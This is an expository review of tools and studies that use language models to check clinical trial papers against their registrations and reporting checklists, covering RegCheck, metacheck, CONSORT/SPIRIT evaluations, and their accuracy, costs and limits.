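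Smaller models have done worse on a similar task. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, asked open models with seven or eight billion parameters whether two outcomes taken from trial papers were the same. The best single model reached an F1 of 0.75, and a vote among three raised it to 0.78. Earlier researchers had reached 0.87 to 0.90 on a version of the same dataset by training BERT, an older kind of language model, for the task. The small models could also be sensitive to the prompt. Recall for Llama 3 fell to 0.33 when the prompt included an instruction to reject outcomes that authors had reported only in part.

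Comparing outcomes is difficult partly because "the same" can be defined in different ways. In that dataset, a planned "log HbA1c", a measure of blood sugar, matches a reported "glycaemic control", while a planned "blood pressure" does not match a reported "systolic BP". Under the element scheme, the first pair would probably be less complete and the second more complete. Applying both systems to the same pairs could give opposite impressions of which authors had been careless, which is a good reason to compare elements separately instead of asking for a single yes or no.

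### The cost of a check

A complete run costs an estimated $0.13 per trial with o3-mini, $0.30 with GPT-4o and $1.80 with o1, or a little over $2 for all three. GPT-4o took 96 seconds. A person then needed about 27 minutes per trial to review the output, much less than the COMPare team spent on each trial, although that team also had to read the papers.

Having people review a model's output is now far more expensive than running the model. Ying and colleagues found 4,574 trials that met their criteria. Running o3-mini on all of them would cost about $600, but one person would need more than 2,000 hours to review the output, roughly a year of full-time work. Whether checking becomes routine therefore depends on how much of that review people can safely skip.

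The models in this test date from 2024 and early 2025. GPT-4o could not process one trial with 45 outcomes because the input or the answer would have been too long, so the team replaced that trial with another. About 1% of eligible trials would have had the same problem. Newer models accept longer inputs, so they can probably process such trials, and they may also do better on the specific measurement.

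### Changes that only add detail

In the raw counts, 696 of the 829 matched outcomes (84%) differed between registration and results. Investigators had also dropped a fifth of the outcomes they registered, and a third of the outcomes in the latest entries were new.

The most common change by far was the addition of a variable type, which happened in 66.3% of matched outcomes. Additions were also the most common change to the specific measurement (12.8%) and the metric (13.9%). In the 75 trials whose definitions the raters assessed in full, only 12.8% of outcomes were completely defined at registration, compared with 74.5% in the latest entries. Only 21.9% of the registered outcomes specified a variable type.

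Much of the apparent change between registration and results comes from the registry's forms. At registration, investigators describe an outcome in free text and can easily forget to say whether they will report a mean or a proportion. When they post results, they choose from a menu with options such as "mean", "median" and "count of participants", so the variable type is usually obvious. Ying and colleagues suggest offering the same menus at registration. This would probably remove more of these apparent changes than any checker could.

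Added detail does not contradict the plan, so it should not count as a deviation, but it can still matter. The blood-pressure investigators might have calculated both the mean change and the proportion of patients below 120, then posted the one that favoured the drug. In either case, the checker would record that the variable type had become more complete. If they posted the proportion, it would also flag the new cutoff, but if they posted the mean, there would be no other sign that they might have chosen between results. Anyone assessing how much a plan limited the investigators' choices should therefore count added details separately from deviations.

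The definition of the time point changed in 34.3% of matched outcomes, but this count uses a strict rule. If the registration lists week 12 and the results cover weeks 12 and 18, the time point counts as changed even though the planned week 12 result is reported. The 7.5% of outcomes with a redefined cutoff look more worrying, because moving a threshold after seeing the data is an easy way to make a result look better.

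### A simpler method on 27,227 trials

A much larger study used a simpler method. In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, without further training, to compare the primary outcomes in a trial's entry at the start of the study with those in its final entry. They asked only for meaningful changes: additions, removals, and substantial modifications to the measure, procedure or time frame. The study covered 27,227 trials that began between 2008 and 2022 and tested drugs regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration.

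The model flagged changes in 11,078 trials, or 40.7%. It found additions in 14.1%, removals in 11.5% and modifications in 33.4%, and some trials had more than one kind. Bulovic and colleagues compared the model's answers with 100 records that people had labelled. Its F1 score was 0.88 for additions, 0.81 for removals and 0.67 for modifications.

Modification, the most common type of change, therefore has the lowest F1 score, at 0.67. Even if no trial had both an addition and a removal, at least 4,105 of the flagged trials had only a modification, and without them the headline rate would be at most 25.6%. An F1 of 0.67 also doesn't show whether the model overcounts or undercounts modifications. A model would get that score if it caught every real modification but half of its flags were wrong, which would double the true count, or if its flags were all correct but it missed half of the modifications,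 which would halve the count. The F1 scores are also rough because they are based on only 100 labelled records.

Modifications are harder to judge than additions or removals because the model has to decide whether a difference in wording changes the meaning. Ying and colleagues split this decision into elements, with long instructions for each. Their better results suggest that splitting helps, but they used different trials and scores, and nobody seems to have run both methods on the same records.

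### Why the rates differ

The two studies' estimates of how often investigators change outcomes appear to conflict, and the estimate from the human coders in Holst's team differs from both.

| | Ying and colleagues | Bulovic and colleagues | Holst and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | All | Primary only | Primary only |
| Trials | 150 randomised trials with posted results | 27,227 trials of FDA-regulated drugs | 1,746 randomised trials at German university medical centres, all with published results |
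| Source of the rate | Human raters, shown a model's answers | GPT-4o | Human raters |
| Added detail | Counts as a change | Counts only if substantial | Counts as a minor change |
| Rate | 67% of registered outcomes changed, another 20% missing | 41% of trials | 23% of trials, 8% with a major change |

Even without other differences, the first two rates could not be compared because their units differ. The trials in the first study had about seven registered outcomes each. If each outcome had a 10% chance of changing, independently of the others, about half of the trials would have at least one change. Looking only at primary outcomes lowers a trial's chance of having a change, while counting every added detail as a change raises it.

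The share of industry-funded trials also affects the overall rate. In Holst and colleagues' sample, 47% of industry-sponsored trials had a change to a primary outcome within the registry, against 14% of the others. Bulovic and colleagues found 47.7% with industry funding and 32.9% without. Industry sponsored about a quarter of the German trials and, judging by Bulovic's figures, funded about half of the drug trials. This difference alone would lead one to expect a higher overall rate among the drug trials.

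Both teams also found that changes had become less common over time. Since Holst's raters were human, these patterns are probably real and not a quirk of GPT-4o. They don't necessarily show worse behaviour by companies, because industry sponsors may keep their entries more up to date, as Holst and colleagues suggest. If so, a careful sponsor would look worse than one that changed its outcome without updating the registry.

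### What the registry comparison leaves out

Neither automated method determines when a change happened. Each compares a version from around the start of the trial with the latest one, so an outcome that the investigators revised in the first week looks the same as one they revised after seeing the results. The trials that Ying and colleagues tested had a median of 11 registry versions, of which the checker compares only two.

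Dates would be fairly easy to add, because the registry records when each version appeared. Holst and colleagues found that 10% of trials changed a primary outcome between the start and completion dates, 9% between completion and publication, and 8% after publication. Changes in the last group must have been decided after someone saw the data, unless the investigators were updating the entry late. Dates are still limited evidence, because the registry data did not show when the investigators closed their dataset.

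Neither method judges whether a change was justified. Ying and colleagues say their checker cannot tell whether a change is important or scientifically sound, and they propose using it to find changes for people to review. The methods also do not check whether the paper disclosed the change. Holst and colleagues did check, and found that 2 of 161 papers on trials with a changed primary outcome reported the change.

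The comparison also leaves out much of the planned analysis, including how the investigators will handle missing data and which patients they will analyse. Protocols and statistical analysis plans contain these details, and investigators had uploaded both for every trial in the Ying sample. But investigators usually upload them with the results, so a checker cannot assume that the uploaded version was in force when the trial began.

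Most readers will see the results in the published paper, which is much harder to compare with a registration. Holst's raters reached a kappa of 0.81 when they compared registry versions with each other, but only 0.46 when they compared the latest version with the paper, partly because it was unclear in some papers which outcome was primary.

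## Comparing a registration with a finished paper

A registry entry has a labelled field for each outcome, but in a paper, authors can describe an outcome anywhere and often do so in several places. A trial's sample size might appear in the abstract as the number of patients randomised, in the methods as the number planned and in a results table as the number analysed. A checker has to find all three and work out which to compare with the plan.

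Many psychology papers report several studies, each with its own preregistration. A checker that compares the plan for Study 2 with the participants in Study 1 will flag a deviation that never happened. Authors also save space by writing that the procedure was the same as in the previous experiment, so the details of Study 2 are in the section on Study 1.

Other details are not in the paper at all. PrereGPT's demonstration, laid out like a RegCheck report, covers a psychology paper with its exclusion rules in a supplement. The excerpts from the preregistration mention screening criteria and a processing script but give no thresholds, so the checker could not determine whether the rules matched.

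The same paper mentions minor deviations from its plan and refers readers to a supplementary table. The checker retrieved that sentence when it checked how missing data were handled, but not when it checked sample size or statistical models, where it found possible deviations. Someone who read only those two rows could conclude that the authors hid changes that the supplement may list.

### Preparing the documents

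In the July 2026 version of their paper, Cummins and colleagues divide RegCheck's work into ingestion, definition, extraction and adjudication (giving the verdict), which they call the IDEA framework. Developers can replace any part without rebuilding the others, and users can try to trace a wrong verdict to the part that caused it. RegCheck is one application of Parity, the team's more general design for comparing research documents.

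The user uploads the paper to RegCheck and either uploads the registration or enters its ClinicalTrials.gov identifier. If the user enters an identifier, RegCheck downloads the registry entry as structured data, so every field keeps its label. The user should still confirm that the report quotes the version of the registration that was current when the trial began.

A paper is usually a PDF, which stores the positions of characters on a page and may not record which column or table they belong to. RegCheck offers two specialised programs to recover the text. In January 2026, the team recommended GROBID for papers that a journal had already typeset and DPT-2 for drafts. If the chosen program finds no usable text, for example in a scanned document, RegCheck tries another. If a table is lost at this stage, no later stage can recover it.

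RegCheck then removes the reference list, where the titles of cited papers could turn up in a search. If the paper contains several studies, RegCheck keeps the relevant one along with the general introduction and discussion. When that study refers back to an earlier one, RegCheck looks for the missing details there. In the January version, a language model did this.

### Finding the relevant passages

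Next, RegCheck splits both documents into short chunks and computes an embedding for each chunk. In January, a chunk was 200 tokens long, or roughly 150 words, and shared 30 tokens with the next. Short chunks give the user passages that are easy to quote, and the overlap helps keep information at a boundary from being split. The July version lets users of the programming interface and command line change the chunk length and overlap. It also ends chunks at sentence endings and section headings, which keeps details of the method separate from the results that follow.

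RegCheck also needs a definition of each dimension to compare. It has presets for psychology, clinical medicine, economics and preclinical animal research, and users can add their own dimensions by writing a label and a definition. Cummins and colleagues leave the choice of dimensions to people because they know of no broad agreement across disciplines about which ones matter. The definition serves as the search query and as part of the instructions for the verdict, so a vague definition can harm both the search and the verdict.

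To find passages, RegCheck embeds the label and definition together as a query *q* and compares it with each chunk *c* by cosine similarity:

cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by their vector lengths means that only their directions affect the score. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Suppose the query about sample size is (2, 1), a chunk about recruitment is (4, 3) and a chunk about ethics approval is (−1, 3). RegCheck would rank the recruitment chunk first, because it scores 11 / (√5 × 5), or about 0.98, while the ethics chunk scores 1 / (√5 × √10), or about 0.14.

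A keyword search supplements the ranking by promoting chunks that ranked just below the cutoff but contain a phrase such as "sample size" or "exclusion". RegCheck also keeps more excerpts from longer documents. The language model receives the chunks around each excerpt for context, while the user sees a short quotation.

A search that ranks passages by relevance returns some even when the document contains nothing relevant. The study in PrereGPT's demonstration had no manipulated variables, but the search for them still returned passages, including one on the cut-offs that a website uses for small, moderate and strong bias. The model correctly concluded that there were no manipulated variables. Missing a relevant passage is a more serious error, because the model cannot take account of a passage that ranks too low to reach it.

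In *Bern-Based AI Tool for more reliable research*, an interview in the University of Bern's uniAKTUELL, Cummins says that the extraction step is completely deterministic and therefore rules out hallucinations. That is a fair description of the quotations, which the software copies from the documents. However, the software can copy the wrong passages, and a language model writes the summaries and verdicts.

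### Judging each dimension

For each dimension, the language model summarises the excerpts from the registration and the paper. It then returns "deviation", "no deviation" or "insufficient evidence" with a short explanation. The summaries and explanations cite excerpts by number, so the user can click through to the source.

By default, RegCheck makes a separate call to the model for each dimension. A mistake about the sample size therefore cannot influence the answer about the hypotheses, and researchers can measure accuracy on each dimension separately. However, some dimensions depend on each other, so RegCheck has an option to include earlier answers in later calls. For example, a model given the primary outcomes is less likely to confuse them with secondary ones. The team recommended this option in January but emphasised keeping answers separate in the July version.

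The model can also give conflicting verdicts on closely related dimensions. In PrereGPT's demonstration, the excerpts for inclusion and exclusion criteria both include the same sentence from the paper about accuracy and response speed. The model found no deviation in the inclusion criteria but could not confirm that the exclusion criteria matched. The second answer is better because neither document's excerpts give the thresholds.

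The finished report has two views. The overview shows each verdict with its explanation and the two summaries. The evidence view puts the full documents side by side, highlights the relevant passages and jumps to a quotation when the user clicks on it. The user can then quickly verify a verdict and look for qualifications that the excerpt left out. In January, a report cost about 40 cents on average with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, and most took between one and ten minutes. The research group pays for use of the public web version.

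### A hypothetical diabetes trial

Cummins and colleagues illustrate the report with an invented trial of a weekly injection for adults with type 2 diabetes. A reviewer enters the trial's identifier, uploads the manuscript and selects the clinical preset, which has eleven dimensions. RegCheck returns "no deviation" for five, "deviation" for three and "insufficient evidence" for three. The last column below translates some of these verdicts into the five verdicts introduced earlier.

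| Dimension | Registration | Paper | RegCheck | Five-verdict equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Change in HbA1c from baseline to week 24 | Proportion with HbA1c below 7.0% at week 24 | Deviation | Undisclosed deviation |
| Exclusion criteria | Kidney function below 30 mL/min | Kidney function below 45 mL/min | Deviation | Undisclosed deviation |
| Sample size | 300 | 212 of a planned 300, stopped early for slow recruitment | Deviation | Disclosed deviation |
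| Secondary outcome | Change in body weight from baseline to week 24 | No passage found | Insufficient evidence | Report silent, unless the supplement covers it |
| Ethics approval number | None | 2020-417 | Insufficient evidence | Plan silent |

The primary outcome has changed from an average to a count of successes. A patient whose HbA1c falls from 7.1% to 6.9% now counts as a success, while one who goes from 10.0% to 7.1% counts as a failure despite improving far more. The same drug can therefore look better on one outcome than on the other. The investigators might have had a good reason for the switch, since 7% is a common treatment target, but they do not disclose the switch in the paper.

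The kidney threshold refers to the estimated rate at which the kidneys filter blood. The registration allowed patients with a rate between 30 and 45 to join the trial, but the paper excludes them, so its result provides no direct evidence about them. If the investigators had raised the threshold after seeing the data, they could also have removed patients who did badly. Cummins and colleagues say this kind of change is almost impossible to catch by eye. That seems exaggerated, because the different numbers are easy to notice once the two sentences are side by side, and RegCheck helps mainly by finding those sentences.

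The early stop is a different kind of deviation because the paper discloses it and gives a reason. Stopping at 212 participants instead of 300 would widen the margin of error by about 19% (√(300/212) ≈ 1.19), which weakens the trial but doesn't make it misleading. RegCheck still gives the early stop the same verdict as the undisclosed change of outcome. A reviewer who counted deviations without reading the explanations would treat the two as equally bad.

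RegCheck found nothing in the manuscript about body weight, the registered secondary outcome. It returned "insufficient evidence" because the result might be in a supplement that the reviewer did not upload. This caution avoids false accusations, but it gives a dropped outcome the same verdict as a missing ethics number. Since investigators often drop outcomes, a reviewer should follow up this verdict as carefully as a deviation.

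The IDEA framework suggests checking whether the software lost a results table during ingestion, the user's definition was too narrow, or the passage ranked too low. The reviewer can search the manuscript and supplement for "weight", "kg" and "BMI" and, if nothing turns up, ask the authors.

One of the rows marked "no deviation" is also worth rechecking. The registration requires a *baseline* HbA1c between 7.0% and 10.0%, while the paper requires a *screening* HbA1c in the same range. Many trials screen patients some time before the baseline measurement, so a patient could qualify on one and not the other. The team probably did not intend this difference, and it may not matter, but a strict definition would count it as a change.

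### Using a chat model instead

A researcher could skip RegCheck, upload the registration and the paper to a chat model, and ask whether they match. Cummins and colleagues object to this for several reasons, which the table lists along with what a careful user could do about each.

| Objection | What a careful user can do |
|---|---|
| The model may compare different dimensions each time | List the dimensions in the prompt |
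| Answers depend on how the user defines each dimension | Write the definitions in advance |
| Different users write different prompts | Share one fixed prompt |
| Answers within a single response influence each other | Start a new conversation for each dimension |
| Checking the answers may take as long as comparing the documents by hand | Ask for exact quotations and search for them in the files |
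| The model's judgement displaces the expert's | Read the quotations before the verdict |

A written procedure can largely remove the first three objections, but a better model will not, because they are about what users ask for. RegCheck's users also have to write definitions unless they accept the presets. It is less clear how much small differences in prompts still matter. One work the team cites on this, by Sclar and colleagues, is from 2023, and models have changed a great deal since.

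The strongest objection to using a chat model is that its output is harder to check. A chat model can misquote a document, so the user has to search the document for each quotation, whereas RegCheck copies quotations from the source and links to their location. The objection about expert judgement applies to both methods, because RegCheck's overview also shows the user a verdict. With either method, the expert has to be willing to overrule the verdict.

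A chat model has one advantage, because many current models can read an entire paper and its supplement at once and do not depend on a search to select the right excerpts. Such a model would have had the sentence about minor deviations in PrereGPT's demonstration available for every dimension. It might still have overlooked the sentence, but RegCheck's model can use only the passages that the search selects.

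No one seems to have published a test of RegCheck against a chat model with a carefully written prompt. The chat model would probably do nearly as well for an author checking a single paper. RegCheck's fixed procedure is more useful to a journal checking hundreds, because editors can compare results across papers and find out where errors arise. Developers could combine the two approaches by giving the model both full documents while keeping RegCheck's definitions and separate calls.

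### Leaving the comparison to the reader

The manuscript checker metacheck can retrieve the registered sample size and show it beside the relevant text from the paper, but it doesn't assess whether the two match. In a demonstration, Scienceverse searched 250 open-access papers from *Psychological Science* for links to AsPredicted, a preregistration site, and found 50 different links. AsPredicted's form has a separate question about sample size, so the software can retrieve that answer directly.

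Metacheck finds the matching text in the paper by searching the methods section for the word "sample" or for a number followed by a word such as "participants". It then shows the whole paragraph. This method takes little computation and is easy to understand, but it depends on the authors' wording. In the study discussed earlier, the paragraph about the 39 lemurs has no number followed by a word such as "participants". The search found it only because the authors also wrote "Our sample included all the individuals available for testing".

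This approach leaves the verdict to the reader, so it cannot produce a wrong one. It suits sample size, which authors usually state in one or two places. It would work less well for a statistical model, where the reader may need to compare formulas and passages from several parts of the paper. In PrereGPT's demonstration, for example, the outcome variables in the preregistered formulas have "logit" in their names, which marks a transformation of the data, but those in the paper's formulas do not. A reader could easily miss this difference even with both passages on the screen.

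*Package 'metacheck'*, the October 2026 manual by DeBruine, Mesquida and colleagues, documents a function that sends a paper and its preregistration to RegCheck and returns a verdict for each dimension. The standard metacheck report looks up preregistrations but does not run this comparison, so users have to request it. This fits Scienceverse's policy of making language models optional throughout its software.

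Even simple retrieval can fail without anyone noticing. In October 2026, Scienceverse listed a fix for a fault affecting papers with AsPredicted links. The software had combined all their preregistrations into one row that matched no paper, so it counted each paper as having none. A researcher using those counts would have concluded that the studies were not preregistered.

### Manuscripts under review

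Peer reviewers usually receive manuscripts in confidence, and uploading one to a web service may break that confidence. Cummins and colleagues ask users not to upload a document to RegCheck if they aren't allowed to share it with an unauthorised person. A reviewer therefore needs permission before uploading such a manuscript to the public version of RegCheck or to a commercial chat model.

In January, RegCheck kept only the quotations it had extracted. The July version also keeps copies of the source documents, including the manuscript, because the evidence view displays them to make verdicts easier to verify. It deletes anonymous users' reports after about seven days and keeps signed-in users' reports until those users delete them. Signed-in users can restrict a report to named people, so an editor could share one with only the assigned reviewers.

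The text also goes to whichever company runs the language model. Providers typically say that they don't store text sent through their APIs or train on it, but the RegCheck team can't control whether they follow this policy. Users can choose an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, but in the public version of RegCheck another company still hosts it.

The safest option is to run everything locally. RegCheck has a command-line version that can use a local embedding model and a local language model, so no text leaves the user's computer. The metacheck function also uses a local server by default. DeBruine and colleagues warn that larger language models generally give better judgements, so a model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop may be less accurate.

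RegCheck's command-line version can partly compensate by asking the model for each verdict several times and reporting the most common answer. If a model is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three runs will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent because if the search missed the passage about body weight, for example, every run will lack it.

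### Users and endorsements

The most important prospective users are Cochrane reviewers, whose reviews combine the evidence on a medical question and often inform treatment guidelines. Cummins told uniAKTUELL that these reviewers must already check for significant discrepancies between registrations and papers but rarely do so because it takes too long. If they find problems, they can flag a study, give it less weight or exclude it.

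INSPECT-SR is a Cochrane-endorsed checklist for judging whether randomised trials are trustworthy, and some of its questions concern registration. According to Cummins and colleagues, the checklist's next version will include RegCheck as an endorsed tool. In an interview, Cummins also said that users in Europe, America and Australia had reported that RegCheck made their work easier, but did not say how many.

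These endorsements are not evidence of accuracy. The July 2026 paper gives no accuracy figures, and no evaluation of RegCheck seems to have appeared since. Cummins and colleagues report that in their informal testing, RegCheck was generally very accurate at extracting text and often caught deviations that team members had missed. They also warn that it can raise false alarms and miss real deviations, and they advise users to verify all its output. They plan to measure its agreement with human raters and to test it on artificial documents with deliberately inserted inconsistencies.

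The team argues that even an imperfect checker could be useful, because people now make so few comparisons and can check its report much faster than they can write one from scratch. This is persuasive for false alarms, which a reviewer can dismiss after reading two quotations, but less so for missed deviations, because a busy reviewer has little reason to investigate a row marked "no deviation". Someone writing a Cochrane review might then give a trial more weight than it deserves.

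## Checking papers against reporting checklists

A checker needs only the paper to apply a reporting checklist, so an editor can use one even when the authors have no public plan, and the software doesn't have to match passages between two documents. The drawback is that the checker has to trust the authors' account of what they planned.

### What CONSORT and SPIRIT ask for

CONSORT applies to papers that report the results of randomised trials. Its companion, SPIRIT (Standard Protocol Items: Recommendations for Interventional Trials), applies to trial protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a protocol as covering a trial's rationale, aim, methods, organisation and ethics. SPIRIT therefore includes details that may never appear in a results paper, such as whether anyone will audit the trial and what care patients will receive after it ends.

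The current version of CONSORT, which Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) present in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, has 30 items. Most concern what happened in the trial, such as how investigators assigned patients to treatments and how many dropped out. A few concern the plan:

| Item | What the paper should report |
|---|---|
| 3 | Where to find the protocol and the statistical analysis plan |
| 10 | Important changes after the trial began, including unplanned outcomes or analyses, with reasons |
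| 14 | The planned outcomes, each with its measurement, metric, method of aggregation and time point |
| 21d and 28 | Which additional analyses the investigators had planned and which they added later |

Item 10 of the CONSORT 2025 checklist replaces two items in the 2010 version, 3b on changes to methods and 6b on changes to outcomes. Neither mentioned unplanned analyses, so the new wording makes it clearer that authors should report a switch of statistical model. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* quotes a good example of a disclosed change. In one trial, fewer patients had died than the investigators had predicted, so the planned sample was too small to detect a difference in deaths alone. The steering committee added a second primary outcome that combined deaths with cardiovascular hospital admissions, and the trial report explains why.

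### A complete report of an unplanned analysis

Suppose the investigators in the blood-pressure trial find no effect on their planned primary outcome, systolic pressure at 12 weeks. In the paper, they name the average change in diastolic pressure from the start of the trial to week 24 as the primary outcome, describe how nurses measured it, and link to the protocol, but they don't mention the switch. A checker would pass the paper on item 14, because the outcome has all four parts, and on item 3, because of the link. The paper breaks item 10, but a checker that reads only the paper can't know this, because a paper from a trial where nothing changed wouldn't mention any changes either.

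A paper can also follow its plan but fail the checklist. If the investigators had analysed systolic pressure at 12 weeks, as planned, but written only "blood pressure at follow-up", the paper would have failed item 14.

The CONSORT explanation cites two comparisons of papers with their protocols, covering 150 trials. About 82 of the papers had changed a primary outcome, and none reported the change. A checker given only the papers could not have distinguished these from the rest on item 10. Hopewell and colleagues also warn that CONSORT is not a tool for assessing quality, so a high score shows only that a paper describes its trial fully.

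### Three models and twenty trials

Models can disagree widely even about how fully a paper describes a trial. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) compared how ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 20 published immunology trials. All three models received the same prompt and scored each of the 37 parts of CONSORT 2010 as 1 (fully reported), 0.5 (partly reported) or 0.

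Average compliance was 80.8% when scored by ChatGPT-4o, 64.4% by Gemini and 54.7% by Claude. A journal that required 90% compliance would have accepted five of the 20 papers using ChatGPT-4o's scores and none using Gemini's or Claude's. Pairwise kappa, weighted to give partial credit for near misses, was 0.31 for Claude and ChatGPT-4o, 0.37 for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.49 for Claude and Gemini.

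The disagreement varied greatly between items. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest of the three models' average scores.

| CONSORT 2010 item | Gap |
|---|---|
| 14b: why the trial ended or stopped | 0.70 |
| 11b: how similar the treatments were, in blinded trials | 0.55 |
| 13b: losses and exclusions after randomisation | 0.53 |
| 18: additional analyses, and whether they were planned | 0.50 |
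| 21: generalisability | 0.48 |
| 12a: main statistical methods | 0.10 |
| 22: interpretation | 0.07 |
| 2a and 2b: background and objectives | 0.00 |

Tsybulnik and colleagues suggest that the models differ in how strictly they treat partial reporting. The scoring rule may also have contributed to the differences in scores, because an item that did not apply to a trial scored 0. If a trial ended on schedule, one model could reasonably give item 14b full marks, and another could call it inapplicable and score it 0.

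Most of the difference between ChatGPT-4o and Claude comes from outside the five items with the largest gaps. Those five gaps add up to 2.76 points out of 37, so they account for at most 7.5 of the 26 percentage points between the two models. On the other 32 items, ChatGPT-4o still scored papers about 0.2 points higher per item on average.

No human scored these trials, so the study cannot show which model was most accurate. Each model also read each paper only once, and some of the disagreement between models might have appeared between two runs of the same model. Human scores would have been an imperfect standard too, since trained reviewers agree only moderately on some items, including deviations from the protocol.

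### Models against human experts

*Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (He, Bian and colleagues, 2025) did compare its 16 models with human scores, on 150 trials. Two methodologists assessed each trial, and a third settled their disagreements. No model had a kappa above 0.28 with the experts. The best F1 was nearly 0.89 for well-reported items, but only 0.385 for missing or inadequate items, which are what an editor needs to find. GPT-4o's F1 for those items was 0.17, which suggests that the 80.8% it gave the immunology papers was too high.

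A larger study suggests instead that GPT-4o is strict. *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* (Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) tested it on 50 trials that experts had already labelled. GPT-4o was usually right when it credited a paper with an item (precision 0.94), but it missed a quarter of the items that papers did report (recall 0.75).

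The prompts probably explain much of this reversal. He and colleagues put the whole checklist into one prompt and told the models to list only the items that were non-compliant or not applicable, so any item a model overlooked counted as compliant. Srinivasan and colleagues asked about one item at a time and required a rationale with each decision. Their expert labels also came from a different dataset, which may have contributed to the reversal.

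Srinivasan and colleagues then ran the cheaper GPT-4o mini on 21,041 trial papers. Average compliance rose from 27% for papers published between 1966 and 1990 to 57% for those published since 2010. The early papers appeared before CONSORT existed, so their authors could not have followed it. Only 2.2% of all the papers included the location of the protocol, which readers need to check the plan. Four reviewers examined the model's decisions on 70 papers and judged 81% correct, 10% partly correct and 8% wrong.

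*Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (Luo, Li et al., 2025) tested six models from early 2024 on CONSORT-AI, which adds 11 items for trials of AI systems. On 41 trials, agreement with a published human review ranged from 61.9% for a version of GPT-3.5 to 86.5% for a version of GPT-4. The models did worst on the criteria for including or excluding input data, averaging 48.8%, perhaps because these are easy to confuse with the criteria for patients. The researchers' own ratings reached a kappa of only 0.65 with the published review, so some of the models' apparent errors may have been defensible readings.

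### Splitting items into questions

Many checklist items contain several requirements. The SPIRIT item on care after a trial, for example, covers both continuing treatment and compensation for anyone the trial harms. A paper that mentions only one of these could pass or fail, depending on who checks it.

Halil Kilicoglu's group at the University of Illinois has tried to remove this ambiguity, working with several of the people who built the registry checker described earlier. They turned 83 items from SPIRIT 2013 and CONSORT 2010 into 119 questions with fixed answer choices. Experts then answered the questions for 100 pairs of documents, each a trial's protocol and its results paper. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, by Jiang, Ying and colleagues, reports an early test in which GPT-4o had an average F1 of 0.856, compared with 0.764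 for always giving the most common answer. GPT-4o's scores on individual questions ranged from 0.495 to 1.

*SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM* (Jiang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the finished dataset and a two-step checker. A small model finds the sentences relevant to an item, and GPT-5 uses them to answer the questions. The checker's F1 was 0.822 on 20 pairs kept for testing. It rose to 0.893 when experts chose the sentences, so poor retrieval accounted for about two-fifths of the shortfall from a perfect score. The checker scored lower than GPT-4o did in the earlier test, but the set-ups differ, so this does not mean that GPT-5 is worse at reading trials.

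The checker did well on questions about whether a paper mentions something, such as plans for care after the trial. It did worse when it had to interpret what the paper reported. For example, when checking whether a paper reported the precision of the estimated effect, GPT-5 sometimes answered yes because the paper gave a standard error or confidence interval for some other quantity.

The human annotators also disagreed most on a question of interpretation, which was whether the authors describe their adjusted analyses as planned or added later. Agreement on this question was 0.33 on a measure similar to kappa, compared with an average of 0.78 across questions and perfect agreement on whether the paper says where to find the protocol. The question is one of those most directly about the analysis plan, and the trial's protocol might have shown what the investigators had actually planned.

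Since 76 of the 119 questions apply to both protocols and results papers, comparing the two sets of answers could serve as a rough plan check. It would catch some omissions but miss many deviations. For instance, the answer to the drug dosing question shows whether a document gives the dose, but not what the dose is. A protocol that specifies 10 mg and a paper that reports 20 mg would get the same answer.

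### When the paper says nothing

Most trials do not stop early, and most papers do not mention early stopping. The four teams that tested models on CONSORT 2010 used different rules to score this omission.

| Team | Answers available to the model | Treatment of silence about early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Compliant, non-compliant, not applicable | Non-compliant |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | Met, not met | Not applicable |
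| Tsybulnik and colleagues | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0 if the model finds it unreported or inapplicable |
| Jiang and colleagues | Yes, no, no text to assess | No text to assess |

The most common systematic error in the He study was to answer "not applicable" when a paper did not mention changes, interim analyses or early stopping. In the Srinivasan study, the model made the opposite error and treated a missing mention as a failure to report. But it could only answer "met" or "not met", so it could not give the answer the researchers considered correct.

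Srinivasan and colleagues dealt with the problem by dropping four items: 3b and 6b on changes to methods and outcomes, 7b on interim analyses, and 14b on stopping. Their compliance rates for 21,041 trials therefore do not measure whether authors disclosed such changes.

Their reading of the checklist seems closer to its wording, since a trial without changes has no changes to report. CONSORT 2025 also now begins the item on stopping with "If relevant". But the stricter rule is more useful for checking a plan, because an author with no changes to report has to write "we made no changes to the outcomes", and someone can compare that claim with the protocol.

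### Writing questions that models answer alike

These studies did not vary the wording of questions to see what makes models agree, but there is some indirect evidence that precise questions help. With the 119 questions, fixed answers and instructions written by experts, the F1 scores of GPT-5 and the open-weight model Qwen-2.5 were only 2.1 percentage points apart, while ChatGPT-4o and Claude differed by 26 points in average compliance. The measures are different, and GPT-5 and Qwen-2.5 read the same retrieved sentences, but the contrast is encouraging.

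A good question asks for a fact and doesn't require the model to set a threshold. CONSORT requires "sufficient details to allow replication" of a treatment, and two models can easily judge sufficiency differently. Asking separately whether the paper gives the dose, the frequency and the duration avoids this. Ordinary code can then combine the answers. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, for example, the rule is that an item counts as reported only if a paper satisfies every question about it, and inapplicable items do not affect the score. Two human reviewers using these rules reached a kappa of 0.81.

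The instructions should also name the most likely wrong answer. He and colleagues found that models often accepted a description of how investigators generated a random sequence as evidence that they had concealed it from the people enrolling patients. Adding a sentence to explain that generating a sequence randomly does not establish that it was concealed might prevent many of these errors.

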